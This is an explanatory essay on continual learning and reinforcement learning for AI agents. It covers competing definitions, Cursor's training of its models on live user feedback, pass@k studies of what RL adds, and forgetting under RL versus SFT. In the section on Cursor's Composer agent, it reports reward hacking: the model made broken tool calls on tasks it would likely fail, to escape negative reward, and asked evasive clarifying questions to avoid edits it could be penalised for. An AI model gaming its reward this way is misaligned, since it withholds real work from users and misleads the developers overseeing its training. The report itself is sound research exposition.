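Kumar and colleagues show the effect with electricity prices that alternate between two fixed patterns, one for each season. A large network learns both patterns and then has nothing left to learn. A small network with room for only one has to relearn the current pattern every time the season changes, so only the small network is a continual learner. Continual learning can therefore be useful in an unchanging world if that world is too complex for the agent, and the big world hypothesis extends this idea to real environments in general. A continual learner isn't necessarily the better agent, since the large network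 forecasts prices more accurately.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps can have the same average reward over unlimited time as one that does well from the start. They suspect that this matters less in a changing environment. Their example is an agent that chooses between two coins and is rewarded for heads. If the coins stay the same, every agent that eventually finds the better coin gets the same long-run average. If new coins replace the old ones at random times, a slow learner loses reward after every replacement. The long-run average would therefore help to rank agents that face a new set of suppliers every week. It is less helpful for an agent that goes through one reorganisation of the accounts in six months, because its early mistakes could be a large part of all its work.

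### Changes that last after release

People who write about AI agents often use a looser definition, under which an agent is a continual learner if it changes during use in ways that last. This is close to a yes-or-no test. An agent is a better continual learner the more often it changes in this way, the less experience it needs to learn useful things, and the more of its earlier abilities it keeps.

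Hou and colleagues also use persistence to distinguish learning during use from ordinary computation. A model might try 20 solutions to a problem and choose the best, but if it retains nothing afterwards, it hasn't learned. Similarly, test-time training, which adjusts weights or a memory to the input at hand, contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps the adjustment for later work.

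Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark for agents, write the general case as

$$(\theta_{n+1},\, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n,\, s_n,\, e_n)$$

The weights are $\theta$, and $s$ is whatever the agent keeps outside them, such as notes or reusable procedures. The new experience, including any feedback, is $e$, and $U$ is the process that turns it into an update. In a frozen model, $\theta$ stays the same and only $s$ changes. Zhao and colleagues count updating $s$ alone as continual learning for an agent, but their separate definition for neural networks requires changes to the weights.

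A lasting change in an agent is not enough to count as continual learning. An agent could save every invoice to a file and never open the file again. Zhao and colleagues note that stored information can help an agent continue a piece of work without making the agent more capable. To test whether an agent has improved, researchers have to give it a series of tasks in which earlier experience is useful and measure how its performance changes along the series.

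The definition leaves open how long a change has to last. Six weeks would be enough for the merchant's first account code, but a lesson about mistakes found only in the year-end audit would have to last much longer.

### Earlier learning that speeds up later learning

*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by the researcher Andrew Lampinen, describes continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Lampinen emphasises cumulative learning, in which tasks build on one another. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts will learn the next one faster, and the new concept may improve her understanding of older ones. Researchers call these effects forward and backward transfer.

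Lampinen thinks continual learning research concentrated on the wrong problems. Forgetting and loss of plasticity are much less severe in large pretrained networks than in the small networks that researchers used to study. He argues that training a language model in several very different stages would not work if either problem were severe. Large models are weaker at using their enormous number of earlier tasks to learn a new field efficiently. They can often learn a new task from material in the context window, but there is no general method for carrying that knowledge into later work.

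Suppose two invoice agents each learn the habits of 30 suppliers and remember them all. The first needs ten corrections from the bookkeeper for every new supplier, including the thirtieth. The second needs ten for its first supplier but only two for its thirtieth, because it has worked out what kinds of habits suppliers tend to have. Both agents change in lasting and useful ways, but only the second, which needs fewer corrections over time, is learning cumulatively. A test of whether old lessons survive would not distinguish them.

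Notes could support some of this, for example with a general remark that new suppliers often bill delivery twice. Lampinen lists notes, document retrieval and further training on material from the context window as remedies, but doubts that any of them is complete, because a model can't fit unlimited notes into its context window or train on every conversation. He thinks a combination might be enough, or AI systems might have to give up the sharp boundary between the context window and the weights.

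He also cautions that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal. A language model might reach new mathematical results even if it learns a new area less efficiently than a mathematician. This caution is relevant to long-horizon agents, because an agent might process six months of invoices perfectly well without meeting the demanding standard of cumulative learning.

### Sample efficiency, generalisation and memory capacity

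Arguments about continual learning often confuse it with three other properties. The first is sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from each example. The invoice agent is very sample-efficient because it needs only one sentence from the bookkeeper to apply a new account code, but the learning doesn't last without a note. The Q-learning agent with the constant step size is less efficient, since it needs many visits to learn each grid, but it never stops learning.

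Generalisation is good performance on cases that differ from those in training. A frozen model trained on thousands of artificial invoices may spot errors in layouts it has never seen, without learning anything from them. An agent that records each supplier's code in a file learns something lasting every time, but it can't work out one supplier's code from another's.

Memory capacity is how much a system can store. An archive can hold every invoice since 1990 without learning anything. A larger memory takes more computation to search, as Kumar and colleagues note, so an agent with limited computation can't make full use of an unlimited memory. In their two-season example, the small network had to keep learning because it lacked capacity.

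These properties still affect how much an agent needs to keep learning and how well it does so. An agent that generalises well has less left to learn after release, and an efficient learner loses less reward after each change in its environment. Lampinen's account connects these properties to continual learning most closely, because it defines a cumulative learner as one that becomes more sample-efficient on new tasks by generalising from old ones.

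### Five hard cases

The table applies the four definitions to cases where intuitions differ. It applies Abel's definition using two bases, the weights alone and the weights plus any stored text.

| Case | Classical definition | Abel's definition | Lasting changes after release | Cumulative learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model retrained every month | Yes, if training continues from the old weights | Yes for the whole process, if it never ends; no for any one version | Yes for the service over a year; no for any one version | Only if later versions learn new things faster |
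| A frozen model with a notes file | No | Depends on the basis | Yes, if the notes improve its later work | Only if the notes speed up new learning |
| A very long context window | No | Depends on the basis | Yes, until the session ends | Possibly, within the session |
| Retrieval from a fixed set of documents | No | No, on either basis | No | No |
| A person with amnesia who keeps a diary | No, if the brain stands in for the weights | Depends on whether the basis includes the diary | Yes, for the person and diary together | Partly |

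Researchers disagree most clearly about whether monthly retraining counts as continual learning. Kumar and colleagues describe a price-forecasting system that trains a new network from scratch each month on the last twelve months of data. They consider this a common but wasteful form of continual learning, because each network starts without what its predecessors learned and can never learn a skill that requires more than a year of data. The definition in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* excludes retraining from scratch. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as continual adaptation if the agent itself decides when to retrain, but point out that engineers usually decide.

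*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short blog post, raises a different objection. It considers a hypothetical in which Anthropic collects successful Claude Code sessions and uses them to train a new model every month. The post argues that this would improve the model's general knowledge of the world but not its knowledge of where it stands in a particular job. In the invoice example, next month's model would be better at bookkeeping but would still lack the paper merchant's code. The argument is good for private facts but weaker for skills such as spotting errors.

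A very long context window would satisfy the looser definition until it filled up, which might not take long. If each invoice took 2,000 tokens, including tool results, and the agent handled 50 invoices a day, a one-million-token window would fill in ten working days. The agent would then need compaction, so by the third week it would depend on something very like a notes file.

In retrieval, software searches a set of documents and puts relevant passages into the context window. Hou and colleagues distinguish this from a memory that the agent also writes to. If the accounts department updates the documents in week six, the agent will start using the new code, but only the department has learned anything. The difference may not matter to the bookkeeper as long as somebody always updates the documents.

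The person with amnesia cannot form new lasting memories, but writes down every correction and reads the diary each morning. In week seven, the person gets the merchant's code right with the diary but not without it. Much of the disagreement about notes files similarly depends on what is being judged, because people who have the model in mind see no learning, while people who have the whole agent in mind see some. The diary also has the weaknesses of a notes file. After a few years, for example, it would take all morning to read. People with amnesia can often still acquire physical skills through practice, even if they don't remember practising, but nothing remains of a frozen model's practice except the text that somebody saved.

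## Where reinforcement learning and continual learning overlap and where they differ

None of the five hard cases depended on whether the system earned a reward. A company could retrain its model every month on new documents or with RL, and the arguments about whether this counts as continual learning would be the same.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns from scores for its own behaviour, and training aims to raise its average score. This training can be brief or continue indefinitely. Continual learning describes when a system learns and what it should keep, whether it learns from rewards, labelled examples, plain text or a person's comments.

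### Four combinations

A system can therefore have either property, both or neither.

| | Learning stops before use | Learning goes on during use |
|---|---|---|
| **Learns from reward** | TD-Gammon, a backgammon program | Cursor's coding models |
| **Does not learn from reward** | A program that has solved checkers | A model updated weekly on new documents |

TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself, with the results of the games as its reward. Its developer froze it for competitions, so any weakness an opponent found would remain. Behdin and colleagues call this approach "train-then-fix" and also cite AlphaGo and systems that steered stratospheric balloons as examples. They think it worked because the environment stayed the same, was easy to simulate, or mattered only for a short time. The models from NVIDIA and DeepSeek belong in the same cell because they go through a lot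 of RL and then stop changing.

For continual learning without reward, suppose a newspaper trains a language model every week on that week's articles. The training minimises

$$L_k(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k} \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $D_k$ is the set of articles from week $k$, $x$ is one of them, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each actual next token. If the city elects a new mayor in week 30, the articles name her, and training makes her name more probable in later sentences about the mayor. Nobody has to score an answer. The newspaper would still have to guard against forgetting, because the new articles could damage what the model knew about last year's budget.

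The checkers program has neither property, yet it performs as well as possible. It has provably solved the game, so, as Behdin and colleagues note, further learning would not improve its results. A language model released after only pretraining and SFT also has neither property, but its results are less impressive.

The table classifies systems, not the problems they face. Behdin and colleagues distinguish continual learning problems, where a system benefits from continuing to adapt, from continual learning methods, which try to prevent forgetting or loss of plasticity. A frozen system can face a continual learning problem, in which case its performance will decline. From week six, this would happen to the invoice agent without notes.

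Whether a problem calls for continual learning can also depend on what the agent sees. A lecture at McGill University (2026) gives the example of an agent that moves between several tasks. If the agent can see which task is active, the problem is ordinary RL, because one fixed policy can contain the right behaviour for each task. If it can't see this, it has to keep adapting. An invoice agent that can look up the current codes can follow one fixed policy all year, while one that can't has to learn each change.

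### Reinforcement learning from Cursor's users

Cursor makes a code editor and trains two of its models on how users respond to them. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the simpler one, Tab. After every keystroke or cursor movement, Tab predicts the programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or reject. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects a very large number of these responses.

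In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best if it shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance gains 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor could have trained a separate filter to block weak suggestions, but it chose to change the model that produces them.

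The policy gradient needs on-policy data, which for Cursor means users' reactions to suggestions from the latest version. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect responses before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025, this took one and a half to two hours. Behdin and colleagues point out that the training method creates this need for fresh data, which would exist even if programmers' habits never changed. NVIDIA, by contrast, can generate fresh attempts on artificial tasks and finish training before release.

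The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is roughly 1.01. Most of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. Tab seems to have learned from training mainly when to show nothing, which fits the earlier argument that a reward is good at selecting among a model's existing behaviors.

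Behdin and colleagues cite these figures as a benefit of never stopping training, but the figures compare a new model with an old one. To measure the benefit of continued training, Cursor would have to freeze a copy of the new model and compare it with the updated version some weeks later.

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method to train Composer, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that simulated tasks can reproduce a programmer's computer well, but not the programmer's behavior. Cursor therefore collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It releases the new version if tests show no clear decline in any ability. The cycle takes about five hours.

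In the company's own comparison on live users doing real work, this training produced modest gains. The share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, while dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and response delays by 10.3%.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, avoiding a negative reward. Later it avoided risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues argue that the reward is harder to exploit in these ways when real users judge the results. Yet Cursor noticed the second problem through its own monitoring, and without a correction the number of edits would have dropped sharply.

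### Which definitions Cursor meets

Cursor's service easily meets the looser definition of continual learning, because its models change after release in ways that affect later work, although each version is frozen and soon replaced. With the weights as the basis, the service also meets the definition that requires an agent never to settle, for as long as the company keeps updating the models.

The classical definition is harder to apply. Each update uses data from the current version, or very nearly so, which resembles the classical setting where earlier data is no longer available. But that definition also covers whether the model keeps what it learned, and Cursor's posts report no measurement of whether the model retains in June what it learned in January. The tests before each release would catch a loss only if one of them covered it.

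A new product version might also lose some of what the previous one learned. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both build on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights were published by the Chinese company Moonshot. If Cursor started Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5 again, the new version lost whatever Composer 2's weights had gained from user feedback, unless Cursor trained on that feedback again.

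There is no evidence for or against cumulative learning. To demonstrate it, Cursor would have to show that its models now gain more from the same amount of feedback than they did a year ago.

Cursor's method, like monthly retraining on Claude Code sessions, would not teach a model the paper merchant's account code, because all users contribute to one shared model. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, but they also say that the training signal is noisy and requires large batches. At 50 invoices a day, the invoice agent would take about 22,000 years to handle as many cases as Tab handles in one day. Cursor's combination of RL and continual learning suits skills that are useful to many users, such as judging when a suggestion is welcome.

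### Labels written as rewards

It is possible to describe learning from labels as learning from reward, which might seem to make the bottom row of the table unnecessary. Abel and colleagues do this for continual supervised learning. At each step the agent sees an object, such as a photograph, and chooses a label for it. At the next step it sees the correct label together with a new object, and it receives the reward

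$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if its label was correct} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Rewarding an agent for each correct label turns a supervised labelling task into a reinforcement learning (RL) task with the same aim, which is to label as many objects correctly as possible. *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard RL textbook, as writing that one can convert any supervised task in this way.

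The converted problem is continual RL only if the labels or objects shift so much that no fixed classifier is best. If one fixed classifier labels everything correctly, the agent can find it and stop learning.

Supervised learning and RL also remain different after this conversion. It adds a reward, but the agent still observes the correct label, so it doesn't have to learn from the reward alone. An agent that answers "cat" and loses a point also finds out that the animal was a dog. If it received only the reward, it would have to guess, as with the account code.

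Another difference is that when a system learns from labels, its answers don't affect what it sees next. Calling a dog a cat does not change the next photograph. An RL system's actions can change what comes next. In 2021, the ride company Lyft introduced a system that uses RL to match drivers with riders and keeps learning while in use. Behdin and colleagues describe how each match moves a driver to another part of the city, which changes the matches available afterwards. A poor match may look fine at first but leave a district without drivers twenty minutes later. An RL system may therefore have to try different actions and work out which of them caused a later result, while a system that learns from labels doesn't need to do either.

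The conversion also fails in the opposite direction. Lyft can't give its system the correct driver for each past request, because that depends on how rides that never took place would have gone.

### Objections from within reinforcement learning

Some of the sharpest criticism of train-then-fix comes from RL researchers. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that their field treats learning as the search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. This suits backgammon, where a program can play until it has mastered the game. They propose treating learning as adaptation instead, and studying agents that keep improving. In support, they quote Sutton and Barto's textbook, in which an agent "is always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives", whether or not it ever reaches the maximum.

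The paper still presents RL as a good candidate for a general science of intelligent agents. It leaves open the important question of how to measure an agent's progress when there is no best solution to compare against.

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) identify four foundations of RL that work against continual learning and suggest a replacement for each.

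The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. Researchers often also assume that the agent can get back to any earlier state. A Go program can do this by replaying the same moves. An invoice agent can't go back to the morning before it paid a fraudulent bill. Elelimy and colleagues prefer a history process, which they write as

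$$e : \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O})$$

The environment $e$ assigns a probability to each possible observation, given the whole history so far and the agent's next action. That probability may depend on all of the history, and no situation needs to recur.

The next foundation is the goal of producing a fixed object, such as an optimal policy, in a training phase and then testing it. If a fixed policy could be optimal, the agent would not need to keep learning. Elelimy and colleagues would instead judge the agent's behaviour throughout its life, treating all past experience as training and all future experience as the test.

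They also object to the expected sum of rewards as a measure. To estimate it, researchers have to start the agent many times from the same point, which the real world doesn't allow. A long-run average has a different weakness, since a high average may only mean that the agent ended up in a fortunate situation that it could not have left. Their replacement, deviation regret, compares the agent with altered versions of itself in the situations it actually met:

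$$\rho(\phi) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( G_t^{\phi} - G_t \right)$$

Here $G_t$ is the reward the agent could expect over the next stretch of time from its situation at step $t$. $G_t^{\phi}$ is the reward it could expect from the same situation if its policy were altered in some systematic way $\phi$. A positive $\rho$ means the alteration would have helped on average.

Suppose the invoice agent receives one bill a week from the paper merchant for 26 weeks and earns 1 for the right code and 0 for the wrong one. The right code is 4100 for the first five weeks and 4200 for the remaining 21. For simplicity, regret here counts only the next bill each time. An agent that always uses 4100 has a regret of (21 − 5)/26, or 0.62, compared with always using 4200. Another agent starts with 4100, makes one mistake in week six and then switches to 4200. Its regret is −0.15 compared with always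 using 4200 and −0.77 compared with always using 4100, so it did better than either fixed rule would have.

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in an earlier and shorter paper with the same title, concede that this measure can't rank agents in general. Each agent's actions lead it into different situations, so two agents' regrets may not be comparable. An agent with an easy job and one with a hard job could both have zero regret. Bowling and Elelimy suggest using the measure to check whether an agent is adapting well, and accept that ranking agents may still require expected reward.

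The last foundation is the episodic benchmark, a test that an agent can restart any number of times. Researchers often divide even Minecraft, which could run indefinitely, into episodes. Elelimy and colleagues want benchmarks without resets and suggest limiting the agent's capacity so that even a modestly sized environment is too complex for it. They add that the four foundations support one another. If every benchmark has an optimal policy, for instance, algorithms that find one and stop learning will look best.

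This criticism applies directly to the RL used on language models. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so the developer has to be able to restore the starting point each time. In a live company, a developer could easily have an agent check the same invoice eight times, but could not easily restart a negotiation with the supplier eight times.

### Is reinforcement learning already continual?

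Sutton, one of the founders of RL, would reject the contrast between RL and continual learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that "all learning is continual" and that the phrase "continual learning" would have made no sense before the recent excitement about AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called RL "basic AI".

Formal definitions of RL allow for continual learning. Abel and colleagues define the RL problem as finding the best-performing agent, and the candidates include agents that never stop learning. The theory doesn't require developers to freeze a model, so frozen models are not evidence that RL can't be continual.

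But this doesn't make the two terms equivalent. The newspaper's model learns continually without any reward, and NVIDIA's training was RL even though it ended. Sutton's broad use of "RL" would also settle the dispute about long-horizon agents by definition, because anything an agent lacked for learning to act well from experience would count as part of RL. The claim that agents need more than RL can be tested only if RL means a particular kind of training.

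### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have a more substantial reason for expecting learning never to end, which they call the big world hypothesis. According to the summary of Javed's version in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy.

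Such an agent has to rely on approximations. An approximation that works well in its present surroundings will work poorly elsewhere, so the agent must revise it as it moves on. This is true even if the world's rules never change, as with the small network in the electricity-price example. Collecting more data before release would not remove the problem, because the agent lacks the capacity to hold everything it could learn from the data.

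The hypothesis is plausible for a robot or a general assistant, but it is weaker for smaller tasks. Checkers turned out to be small enough that it doesn't apply. The invoice agent's difficulty with the paper merchant's code has little to do with size, since any model can easily store a four-digit number. Limited capacity might matter more for spotting errors across thousands of suppliers with different habits.

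Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital, they consider synthetic data "a big mistake" and estimate that large language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. They want to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that resets little-used parts of a network during training. The algorithm is mainly meant to preserve plasticity, so curing forgetting would be a further achievement. The two founders described these ambitions in an interview, and a working agent would be much better evidence.

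Behdin and colleagues use the hypothesis to advise companies. They argue that an RL system should never stop learning if it can't reach the best policy and still receives a reward after release. They give four reasons why the system's situation will change: its own actions alter the environment, as at Lyft; the environment also changes from other causes; the people in charge revise their goals; and events occur that training did not cover.

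A toy experiment in their paper isolates the effect better than Cursor's figures do. A program has to control a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while a program that keeps learning maintains its performance. The researchers chose a form of change that defeats a fixed policy, so the result is little evidence of how often real jobs change in this way. At Lyft, the learning system brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue, which the company attributes to learning during use. Lyft tested the system by alternating between policies in live operation.

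A developer can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release, but Behdin and colleagues point out that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe as its surroundings change. Learning from live rewards brings failures of its own, as Composer's broken tool calls and evasive questions show. Cursor can respond to such failures because it tests every version and monitors a large number of users. A small firm with one invoice agent would find this harder.

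Much of this work comes from researchers at the University of Alberta and its associated institute, Amii, including Sutton, Javed, Elelimy and Behdin, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem from the number of papers.

Behdin and colleagues limit their position to systems with a trustworthy reward, but accept that feedback may be rare, late or missing. The invoice agent is a borderline case because its clearest score, the year-end audit, arrives after its six-month job ends, and most of its feedback during the job is in words from the bookkeeper.

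## What reinforcement learning adds to a model and what it erases

A developer might train the invoice agent with RL until it finds nearly every planted error. The training could give the agent a new ability or only make it use an existing one more often. It could also damage other abilities, such as writing a polite email to a supplier. Researchers have tested for both new abilities and damage to old ones, mostly on models with 1 to 32 billion weights, which are far smaller than NVIDIA's or DeepSeek's.

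### Solving a problem at least once

A model that fails a problem once may still be able to solve it, so researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the formula, which *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses to measure how many problems a model can cover, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

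A model's score on a test is the average over all the problems.

Suppose a base model (the model before RL) solves each problem in a test 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. After RL, the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 50% on both measures. The trained model is much better for someone who wants a single answer, but the base model overtakes it at 35 attempts because it can still solve the problems that the trained model never solves.

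Researchers call it a crossover when the base model overtakes the RL-trained model as both get more attempts at each problem. When this happens, RL has made some solutions more frequent and others rarer. If the trained model stays ahead however many attempts both get, RL has probably enabled it to solve problems the base model could not.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen and Llama models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The models took six mathematics tests, as well as tests of programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, in one case by nearly 30%, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts per problem on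 the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version.

With so many attempts, a model can find the right answer by luck. The answers to AIME competition problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On each of 25 school mathematics problems, the base model had succeeded in fewer than 5% of its attempts, but for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The same was true of five out of six AIME problems. The base models also did better in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

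"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that base models can already produce the reasoning seen in their RL-trained versions. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

This design can show that the base model could produce a solution, but not that anyone could have used it, because a user with 128 different answers needs a way to identify the correct one. The results also apply only to the amount and kind of RL these models received.

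Liu and colleagues made that objection in 2025 with ProRL, a model they trained with RL for longer than usual. They reported gains from the longer training and attributed the crossover to training that stopped too early. A study like theirs can show that a limit found after a short run is not a limit of RL in general. It is harder to show that the base model could never have solved a problem, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would fail all of 256 attempts 97% of the time and appear to lack the ability.

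### Re-tests in 2026

The points on a pass@k curve all come from the same attempts, so bad luck that lowers one point usually lowers its neighbours too. Two curves can therefore appear to cross by chance. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, counts a crossover only if the trained model is reliably ahead at some number of attempts and reliably behind at a larger one. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for testing several models at once.

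The limit on response length also affects the result. Base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of one base model's answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, an RL-trained version of it, and the base model did not overtake DeepScaleR. It did when the limit was raised to 32,000 tokens, which cut off only 5.6% of its answers.

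Yang then used the longer limit for a cleaner test, with 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems, none of them in DeepScaleR's training data. The base model overtook both DeepScaleR and ProRL somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Longer training therefore didn't prevent a crossover for ProRL on these problems. Two models with 7 billion weights showed no reliable loss, so a crossover isn't an inevitable result of RL.

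The base model solved two AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each, but ProRL solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. On average, RL helped with hard problems. The loss came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. On most of these, it still failed when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

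A few such problems can lower pass@k while average accuracy rises. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, which gives a pass@256 of 92%. RL raises the success rate to 7% on one problem and lowers it to 0.01% on the other. The average success rate rises from 1% to 3.5%, but the average pass@256 falls to 51% because the model almost never solves the second problem.

Yang also trained a single base model with 1.5 billion weights in several ways and gave each version up to 4,096 attempts at 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained with SFT stayed ahead throughout. This is the most informative of the comparisons because all versions started from the same model and had so many attempts, but it covers only one small model and one subject.

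Claims that RL improves a model outside its training subject need similar care. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, a paper on a set of RL-trained models, reported that training on mathematics raised one model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 38.0% to 56.6%. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) re-tested that model before and after the training. With a fixed procedure for finding the answer in each response, it scored 53.6% before and 57.4% after. When only answers inside the requested box counted, it scored 24.0% before and 55.8% after. So most of this model's apparent gain in general knowledge seems to come from learning where to write the answer.

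### Reliable steps in a long task

A model can also gain a new ability without learning any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a base model may be able to do each step of a long problem but almost never complete all of them correctly. RL may then make the whole sequence reliable without adding knowledge.

If a base model independently succeeds at each step of a 100-step task 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 5 billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 98%, the model completes the task about 13% of the time. The base model would almost certainly fail in any realistic number of attempts, so in practice the trained model has gained an ability. RL would probably have to begin with shorter tasks, since a model that never completes the long one never earns a reward for it.

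This possibility matters more for long-horizon agents than the results on competition mathematics do. A pass@k test can detect a base model's ability to solve a problem if it succeeds once in 100 attempts, but not if it would need billions. Whether training then produces a new ability or a more reliable old one is largely a matter of wording, and the distinction hardly matters to a company whose agent can now finish a month's accounts.

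### Forgetting after training on one task

RL can make a model lose solutions to the kind of problem it is trained on, but it damages unrelated abilities much less than SFT does. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen and Llama models on one task at a time, then tested them on the other tasks, on harder mathematics and on two sets of safety questions. In SFT, the models learned to reproduce correct responses from a much larger Llama model. RL used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the results in percentage points for a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

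| Training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss on other tasks | RL: gain on the task | RL: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is a small improvement. A comparable Qwen model lost less from SFT, between 5.6 and 29.2 points, and almost nothing from RL. On a test of ordinary conversation, the Llama model's answers beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training. That rate fell to 0% after SFT on arithmetic puzzles but was 42.0% after RL on the same puzzles.

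Chen and colleagues looked for the cause by removing parts of GRPO. Dropping the penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in nearly all cases. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method that doesn't compare attempts within a group, generally learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. That left on-policy data as the main explanation. SFT on correct answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. A developer can therefore get much of RL's protection against forgetting with SFT if the examples come from a recent version of the same model.

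To keep overly aggressive training from skewing the comparison, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and retaining older abilities. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. RL improved performance on the new task while scores on older abilities hardly changed, whereas similar improvements from SFT came with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics. As in the Princeton experiments by Chen and colleagues, on-policy methods caused less forgetting whether or not they also learned from failed attempts.

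Fixed examples can also become outdated during training. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to judge which problems they could solve. When a model was trained with SFT on fixed labels, its ability to solve mathematics problems declined, but the labels still described its earlier ability. With RL, the models' problem-solving ability was 100.3% and 102.8% of its original level, and their judgments stayed consistent with what they could do.

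### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues also propose predicting forgetting from the new task alone. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far training has moved a model's probabilities from their original values. For each possible response, one takes the logarithm of the original probability divided by the new one. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the original probabilities.

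Suppose the invoice agent reports a duplicated delivery charge in one wording 60% of the time, reports it in another equally good wording 30% of the time, and misses it 10% of the time. RL rewards both wordings, so it might change these figures to 66%, 33% and 1%:

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.66} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.33} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.01} = 0.14$$

SFT on examples that all use the second wording might change them to 9%, 90% and 1%, which gives a KL divergence of 1.04. Both versions find the duplicate 99% of the time, but the SFT version has moved much further from the agent's original behaviour.

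A toy experiment tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. A small network learned to classify images of digits and clothing, then trained further on digits alone, where any answer with the same parity as the digit counted as correct. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the size of its weight changes accounted for at most 58%. In the experiments with language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

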